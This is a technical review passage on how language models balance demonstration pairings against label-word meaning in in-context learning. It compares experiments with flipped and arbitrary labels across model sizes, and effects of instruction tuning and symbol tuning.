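### Sentiment in prompts with arbitrary labels

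Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpret and Improve In-Context Learning via the Lens of Input-Label Mappings*, looked for the class inside the model when the label words in the prompt could not reveal it. They mainly used Mistral-7B on SST-2, with 16 demonstrations and arbitrary labels such as "0" and "3". The ordinary logit lens produced meaningless word fragments in every layer, with no sign of sentiment.

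They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The method first subtracts the average vector, which removes whatever all the prompts have in common. When they put these directions through W_U, the highest-scoring words in layer 15 included "negative", "unhappy" and "harsh" for one component, and "positive", "praise" and "happily" for another. Sentiment words appeared in layers 14 to 21. From layer 22, number words such as "zero" became prominent, matching the type of label in the prompt.

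Sun and colleagues tested whether the model uses these directions by adding different amounts of the negative component in layer 15. As they added more, the logit of the label for negative reviews rose steadily and the logit of the other label fell. The margin between the labels moved by about 4 nats over the range they tested. A direction associated with sentiment words therefore influenced the choice between labels that had nothing to do with sentiment.

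The model then seems to look up information at the label positions. Sun and colleagues identified heads, mostly in layers 18 and 19, that attended to labels of the query's class. When they swapped the attention that 20 of these heads gave to the two labels, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 11%. The model usually gave the opposite label, whereas simply disrupting the heads would have left it guessing, with about 50% accuracy.

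Sentiment components also appeared in Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2-72B, but exchanging attention had a weaker effect in these models. Accuracy fell to 50%, 41% and 64% respectively, so only Llama 3 70B was wrong more often than right. Either other heads also supply the label or the researchers exchanged too few heads.

### A shared class or several kinds of information

The patches by Tao and colleagues and the shifts by Sun and colleagues show that later layers use information about the class, so this information is not just decodable. It is less certain that the model represents the class the same way for every set of labels. Tao and colleagues copied the whole vector, which could include the class, the query's text and the natural label word in separate directions. Sun and colleagues made a more specific change, to one direction. To test whether label sets share that direction, one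 could find it in prompts with one pair of arbitrary labels and add it to prompts with other labels, including natural ones.

The order of the layers is at least consistent with the model working out the class first. In Mistral-7B, the sentiment components are clearest in layer 15, answers for film reviews transfer to arbitrary labels in layers 17 and 18, and most of the heads that choose between labels are in layers 18 and 19. The two groups may have used different versions of the model, so differences of a layer or two mean little.

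Even if the model has a shared class representation, it need not be the meaning of a label word. With natural labels, "negative" is both the class of a bad review and the word the model should output. Arbitrary labels separate the class from the output word, and Sun and colleagues still found sentiment in the middle layers when the labels were arbitrary.

However, the class and the word are probably related, since the sentiment directions score highly for words like "negative". Cho and colleagues found a similar overlap at the label positions. If the class direction at the answer position also raises the probability of the natural label, working out the class would itself contribute to P. The model would then favour the natural label before it looked up any demonstration, and flipped demonstrations would have to outweigh that bias.

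## How model size and later training change the weight of label meaning

Models differ in how strongly they favour a label for its meaning compared with how strongly they follow the demonstrations. Gao and Gao measured both influences in four sizes of Qwen3 and in a version of Qwen3-4B that had gone through post-training, the later training that turns a base model into a chat assistant.

### Splitting the margin into R and P

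The prompts covered four distinctions: animals or food, English or Spanish, question or statement, and good or bad implied sentiment. Each prompt had twelve demonstrations and came in four versions that differed only in the two label words. The labels were symbols such as "foo" and "bar", rare words such as "zorp" and "quil", the natural words for the classes, or the natural words swapped between the classes.

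With natural labels the margin is R + P, the part that follows the demonstrations plus the part that follows word meaning, and with flipped labels it is R − P. In Qwen3-4B the two margins were 5.40 and 0.35 nats:

R = (5.40 + 0.35) / 2 ≈ 2.87

P = (5.40 − 0.35) / 2 ≈ 2.52

A flipped margin of 0.35 nats gives the flipped label odds of only 1.4 to 1. But the margin is the difference between two influences, each of which would give odds of more than 12 to 1 on its own.

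### Where the meaning of a label enters

The reader heads copy whichever label follows matching text, so the lookup produces R. P depends on a link between the query's content and a particular word, such as a sentence about a horse and the word "animal". The model learned that link in pretraining and can use it without reading the label positions.

Gao and Gao conclude that P lies outside their circuit. One of their reasons is that removing all MLPs except the late ones in the circuit reduced the margin by 3.8 nats with natural labels and only 1.1 with symbols. If both figures are for Qwen3-4B, however, each loss is about 70% of the intact model's margin with those labels, so the removal may simply have done general damage in proportion to the original margin.

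The attention heads provide better evidence. When Gao and Gao kept 189 heads at the answer position and replaced the outputs of all the others with averages, P rose by 2.8 nats. The other heads were evidently lowering P on balance, so they can't be its main source.

P still seems to depend on some of the 189 heads. In the post-trained model, keeping only the 189 heads left P slightly higher than before, while keeping only 189 random heads lowered it by 5.98 of its 6.75 nats. P most likely depends on the heads that bring the query's class to the answer position, because looking up a label and choosing a word by its meaning both require the class. If so, R and P share their first step and differ after that. Removing those heads and measuring P would test this.

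### Why word labels involve more reader heads

The heads that Gao and Gao had identified using unrelated labels were not enough for natural labels. Keeping only those heads lowered R by 2.16 out of 2.86 nats in Qwen3-4B, 1.50 out of 2.67 in SmolLM3-3B and 1.44 out of 2.71 in Llama-3.2-3B. They then tested the remaining heads one at a time on prompts with natural labels and added 110 heads in Qwen, 52 in Llama and 15 in SmolLM3. They had predicted at most ten in Qwen's later layers but found 37.

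Some of the new heads in Qwen gave 40–70% of their attention to labels that matched the answer. With symbols as labels, they attended the same way but barely affected the margin. Apparently, their output matrices can turn the value at "animal" into support for that word, but can't do the same for "foo".

With all 189 heads kept, R in Qwen did not differ significantly from its value in the intact model. The enlarged sets preserved 86% of R in Llama and 81% in SmolLM3. However, these tests are sensitive to the choice of replacement outputs. Gao and Gao first took these outputs from the next prompt in their file. That prompt often contained the same sentences with the labels swapped, so the replacement introduced the opposite pairing. Correcting this reversed one of the SmolLM3 results.

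When symbols replace natural labels, the margin falls partly because copying (R) weakens. In Qwen3-4B it fell by 3.78 nats. Losing P accounted for 2.52 nats of that drop, and weaker copying accounted for the other 1.26, or a third.

### Four sizes of Qwen3

Wei and colleagues found that large models follow flipped labels and small ones mostly don't. The Qwen3 results show how the two influences change with size. All figures except the ratio are in nats.

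| | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R, the part that follows the demonstrations | 1.07 | 1.72 | 2.87 | 3.90 |
| P, the part that follows word meaning | 1.10 | 1.58 | 2.52 | 2.85 |
| P ÷ R | 1.03 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Margin with natural labels | 2.18 | 3.30 | 5.40 | 6.74 |
| Margin with flipped labels | −0.03 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 1.05 |
| Margin with symbols | 0.32 | 0.87 | 1.62 | 2.43 |
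| Margin with rare words | 0.62 | 1.12 | 1.57 | 1.88 |
| Brake heads' hold on word meaning | 1.73 | 2.06 | 3.61 | 4.03 |

Wei and colleagues presumed that larger models have stronger associations with label words, and in this family they do. P grew 2.6-fold and R 3.6-fold from the smallest model to the largest. Most of this divergence came between the 4B and 8B models, where R rose by 36% and P by 13%.

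The larger models did this with readers, brakes and the repeat signal, all of which were already present at 0.6B. The effects of removing single readers added up to 2.1 nats in the smallest model and 5.9 in the largest. The repeat signal's effect did not grow with model size. Adding the signal to prompts without repeated labels raised the margin by 1.75, 0.95, 0.25 and 1.11 nats, from the smallest model to the largest.

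With symbols as labels, the margin rose from 30% of R at 0.6B to 62% at 8B, which fits the finding that small models lose more accuracy with unrelated labels. With rare words, it fell from 58% to 48%, so the effect of size depends on which unrelated labels the experimenter picks.

All of these results come from one model family with at most 8 billion parameters, and the four models may not be independent cases. The 4B and 8B models both have 36 layers, and their five strongest readers and five strongest brakes sit at the same positions. The two smaller models, with 28 layers each, also share their top two brakes. Gao and Gao can't tell whether this overlap comes from how the models were initialised, the order of the training data or the task.

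Some of their predictions about size were also wrong. They expected a negative flipped margin at 1.7B, but it was 0.14 nats, with a confidence interval that includes zero. They expected a margin below 0.3 nats with rare words at 0.6B, but it was 0.62 nats.

### How gradual growth can look like a sudden change

Accuracy on flipped prompts depends on whether R or P is larger, so it can change abruptly while both grow smoothly. Suppose a small model has R = 1 and P = 2, and each eightfold increase in size triples R and doubles P. The growth in Qwen3 was similar, about 2.8-fold for R and 2.1-fold for P. Suppose also that margins across prompts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 nat.

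| Relative size | R | P | Average flipped margin | Answers that follow the flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 16% |
| 8 | 3 | 4 | −1 | 16% |
| 64 | 9 | 8 | +1 | 84% |

Someone who measured only accuracy would see no change over the first eightfold increase in size and a new ability after the second. PaLM's sizes of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters are about this far apart. This may be why the ability to follow flipped labels seemed to emerge suddenly with scale, but that is an inference, because nobody has reported R and P for PaLM and the starting values in this example were chosen to make the point clear.

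Qwen3 shows a milder change, because R and P are already nearly equal in its smallest model. With the same spread of 1 nat, its average flipped margins imply that 49%, 56%, 64% and 85% of answers would follow the flipped labels. With a spread of 2 nats, the figures would be 49%, 53%, 57% and 70%. Greater variation between prompts therefore also makes the change look less sudden.

### Whether the brake heads cause the change

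Some brake heads also push against the answer that a label's meaning favours. To measure how strongly these heads restrain word meaning, Gao and Gao removed heads one at a time and added up the increases in P, counting only heads whose removal clearly raised it. They identify this total as the quantity that rises with the flipped margin.

The correlation is weak evidence that the brakes cause the change, because the margin with symbols, the total effect of the readers and R also rise at every size. The sizes of the increases don't match well either. From 1.7B to 4B the brakes' hold grew by 1.55 nats and the flipped margin by 0.21, while from 4B to 8B the hold grew by 0.42 and the margin by 0.70. Part of the jump at 4B may also come from the search, which covered 288 heads in each of the two smaller models and 640 in each of the larger ones.

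The size of the hold relative to P also matters. If the effects of single heads add up, P without the brakes would equal P plus the hold.

| | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P without the brakes (nats) | 2.83 | 3.64 | 6.13 | 6.88 |
| Share that the brakes remove | 61% | 57% | 59% | 59% |

By this estimate, P would be well above R in all four models without the brakes. But the brakes remove about the same share in each model, so they don't explain why P falls relative to R. The estimate is rough because removing many heads together often has a different effect from the sum of the single removals. A direct test would be to weaken or strengthen the brakes in one model and see whether its flipped margin moves to that of a smaller or larger model.

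### A theory based on noisy labels

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, argue that model size has an effect because a larger model uses more features of the input and therefore also picks up more noise. They prove this for two simplified kinds of transformer.

The simpler case is linear regression. Each input is a vector x drawn from a normal distribution, and its label is the number w·x, where w changes from one prompt to the next. The model has a single layer with one attention head and no softmax. Shi and colleagues measure its size by the rank r of its combined query and key matrix, the number of independent directions the model can use to compare inputs. They show that the best model of rank r uses only the r directions in which the inputs vary most.

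They then add random noise with variance σ² to the labels of M demonstrations. Suppose the correct answer depends only on directions that a model of rank r already covers. A larger model of rank r′ then has an extra squared error of about

(r′ − r) / M × (S + σ²)

where S is the variance of the noise-free labels. The approximation requires long prompts in pretraining. With 16 demonstrations, ranks of 4 and 12, and S = 1, the larger model's extra error is 0.5 without label noise and 1.0 when σ² = 1. Each additional direction is one more thing to estimate from the same few demonstrations, and here the additional directions contain nothing useful. If the answer does depend on them, the larger model has an advantage that can outweigh the noise.

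In the other case, the model has two layers and several heads, and the label depends on whether two hidden binary features agree. A model with few heads learns only the important features, while one with more heads learns all of them. If two of eight features are important, the best small model has four heads and the best large one has eight. Irrelevant input features then cause half as much noise in the small model as in the large one. The proof assumes that tasks involving the less important features are rare in pretraining.

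The theory is a poor fit for flipped labels, which are consistently reversed instead of noisy. In the regression model, the prediction for a query x_q is a weighted sum of the demonstrations' labels:

prediction = (1/M) × Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · U x_q)

Here U is the combined query and key matrix. Flipping the sign of every yᵢ flips the sign of the prediction, whatever the rank of U. In the other setting, every head in the best models has a counterpart with the opposite sign, so flipping all the labels leaves the output unchanged. Models of all sizes therefore follow the flipped demonstrations in the first setting, and none do in the second. Neither setting reproduces the contrast between small and large language models, because the labels in the theory are numbers with no prior meaning, so nothing corresponds to P.

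The theory fits random labels better, because they behave like noise. It agrees with Kossen and colleagues, who found that random labels reduced confidence more in a 40-billion-parameter Falcon model than in a 7-billion-parameter one. It agrees less well with Pan and colleagues, who found that accuracy with random labels hardly changed with model size.

Shi and colleagues also tested Llama models of up to 70 billion parameters on five two-class datasets, with 16 demonstrations. As the share of flipped labels rose, accuracy fell more in the larger models and barely changed in the smaller ones. This supports Wei and colleagues' observation, but it doesn't show that extra features are the cause.

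Shi and colleagues came closer to testing the proposed mechanism by adding an irrelevant sentence to film reviews and measuring attention between the labels and both the review and the added sentence. Llama 2 13B attended mainly to the review, while the 70B model attended to both. But the experiment compared only two models and measured attention only in their final layer. In the models that Gao and Gao examined, information about the class reaches the label positions in much earlier layers.

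### Instruction tuning

Instruction tuning trains a model further on tasks phrased as instructions. Wei and colleagues compared the three PaLM models with their instruction-tuned versions, called Flan-PaLM. The tuning used a large collection of language tasks, some with demonstrations in the prompt.

With unrelated labels, Flan-PaLM usually did better than PaLM. The 8-billion-parameter version beat PaLM 8B by 9.6 percentage points on average and nearly matched PaLM 62B. The gain was 28 points on SST-2, but on the dataset of subjective and objective sentences, instruction tuning made the 8-billion model 23 points worse. With only one demonstration per class, Flan-PaLM scored close to zero on most datasets, probably because it answered with words other than the labels "foo" and "bar".

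With flipped labels, tuning had the opposite effect. PaLM's accuracy, measured against the original labels, fell as low as 31%, while no Flan-PaLM model fell below chance. On every dataset, each Flan-PaLM model followed the original labels more than its PaLM counterpart did. Wei and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning strengthens the influence of both the examples and the labels' meaning, but strengthens the influence of meaning more. For example, if R rose from 2 to 3 nats and P from 1 to 4, the margin with unrelated labels would improve, but the margin with flipped labels would fall from +1 to −1.

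Gao and Gao found a different pattern in the post-trained version of Qwen3-4B.

| | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| R (nats) | 2.87 | 7.30 |
| P (nats) | 2.52 | 6.75 |
| P ÷ R | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Margin with flipped labels (nats) | 0.35 | 0.55 |

R and P both grew about 2.5-fold, although Gao and Gao had expected only P to grow. Multiplying R and P by the same factor makes a model more confident without changing which label it prefers. The odds in favour of the natural label rose from about 220 to 1 to over a million to 1, while the balance on flipped prompts hardly changed. P rose slightly relative to R, but the difference is within measurement uncertainty.

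The increase after training seems to be specific to word labels, unlike the improvement with "foo" and "bar" in Flan-PaLM. On a separate set of prompts with unrelated labels, replacing the output of all heads at the answer position produced losses of 0.60 nats with symbols and 1.00 with rare words in the post-trained model, compared with 0.69 and 0.95 in the base model. If the training had scaled up every margin 2.5-fold, these losses should have grown as well.

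The base model's 189 heads kept 79% of R in the post-trained model, so post-training left most of the lookup in place. Removing the other heads in layers 16 to 27 raised P by 4.9 nats in the post-trained model, compared with about 2 in the base model. Gao and Gao take this as a sign that post-training added braking. But P itself grew by a similar factor, so the braking may only have grown in proportion to P.

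Wei and colleagues found that tuning shifted the balance clearly towards label meaning, but in Qwen3-4B the balance barely changed after post-training. Gao and Gao still present their Qwen3-4B result as agreeing with Wei and colleagues, because the post-trained model partly follows the usual meaning of flipped labels. Other comparisons support Wei and colleagues' finding. In Krishna Kumar's SST-2 results, Llama-3.1-8B followed flipped labels less often after instruction training. Shi and colleagues report that flipped labels affected base Llama models at least as much as the chat versions.

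The content of the training may explain the difference. Flan-PaLM's training tasks had natural labels, so a label's meaning always agreed with its pairing in the demonstrations, and relying on meaning never led to a wrong answer. Other kinds of post-training may contain few such tasks. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 was also trained to follow instructions but still mostly followed flipped labels, so instruction training evidently doesn't in itself prevent a model from following them. The experiments also used different numbers of demonstrations and different measures, so some of the difference may not come from training.

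### Training on arbitrary labels

If natural labels in the training data make a model rely on meaning, replacing them should have the opposite effect. Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models*, tested this on Flan-PaLM. (Jerry Wei is the first author of both this paper and the one that compared PaLM with Flan-PaLM.)

The fine-tuning used prompts from 22 classification datasets, without instructions and with arbitrary labels drawn from a set of about 30,000 numbers, letter combinations and words. Each prompt had 2 to 10 demonstrations per class. Most of the effect appeared within 1,000 to 2,000 training steps, far fewer than the tens of thousands used for instruction tuning.

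The tests used eleven new datasets, new arbitrary labels and four demonstrations per class. The table shows average accuracy in percent before and after symbol tuning. Guessing would score 42.4%.

| Labels and instructions in the prompt | Flan-PaLM 8B | Flan-PaLM 62B | Flan-PaLM 540B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural labels, with instructions | 63.9 → 57.6 | 74.3 → 75.5 | 82.2 → 84.4 |
| Natural labels, no instructions | 61.6 → 54.3 | 70.0 → 70.8 | 77.4 → 78.8 |
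| Unrelated labels, with instructions | 42.4 → 58.2 | 57.0 → 71.4 | 70.7 → 80.0 |
| Unrelated labels, no instructions | 44.2 → 52.8 | 50.5 → 60.3 | 58.1 → 63.6 |

Symbol tuning improved all three models' performance with unrelated labels. The gains were largest on prompts with instructions, even though the tuning prompts had none. An instruction can specify which distinction matters, but the model still has to learn from the demonstrations which symbol stands for which class. Symbol tuning seems to have improved this learning in particular.

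Symbol tuning raised agreement with flipped labels on two-class tasks by 26.5 points in the 8B model, 33.7 in the 62B model and 34.0 in the 540B model. The tuning data contained no flipped labels, so the models had learned more generally to follow the pairings of inputs and labels in the prompt. But agreement started far below chance, and after tuning the average was still not significantly better than guessing, although the models followed flipped labels well on a few datasets. Symbol tuning mostly restored the ability that PaLM had before instruction tuning.

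We can't tell from these accuracies whether symbol tuning raises R or lowers P, since either would improve accuracy with flipped labels. Better results with unrelated labels suggest a larger R. The 8B model's accuracy with natural labels fell by 6 to 7 points, which suggests a smaller P, and Wei, Hou and colleagues suspect that this model overfitted and lost some of its prior knowledge. The larger models' accuracy with natural labels barely changed, but this could hide a drop in P because R and P support the same answer there. Measuring the natural and flipped margins before and after tuning would separate the two effects.

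When only 16% of the training mixture was symbol-tuning data and the rest was instruction data, models already gained most of the improvement with unrelated labels. The ability to follow flipped labels kept improving as the share of symbol-tuning data rose. One explanation is that a little practice with arbitrary labels is enough to strengthen R, while every natural label left in the training data keeps reinforcing P.
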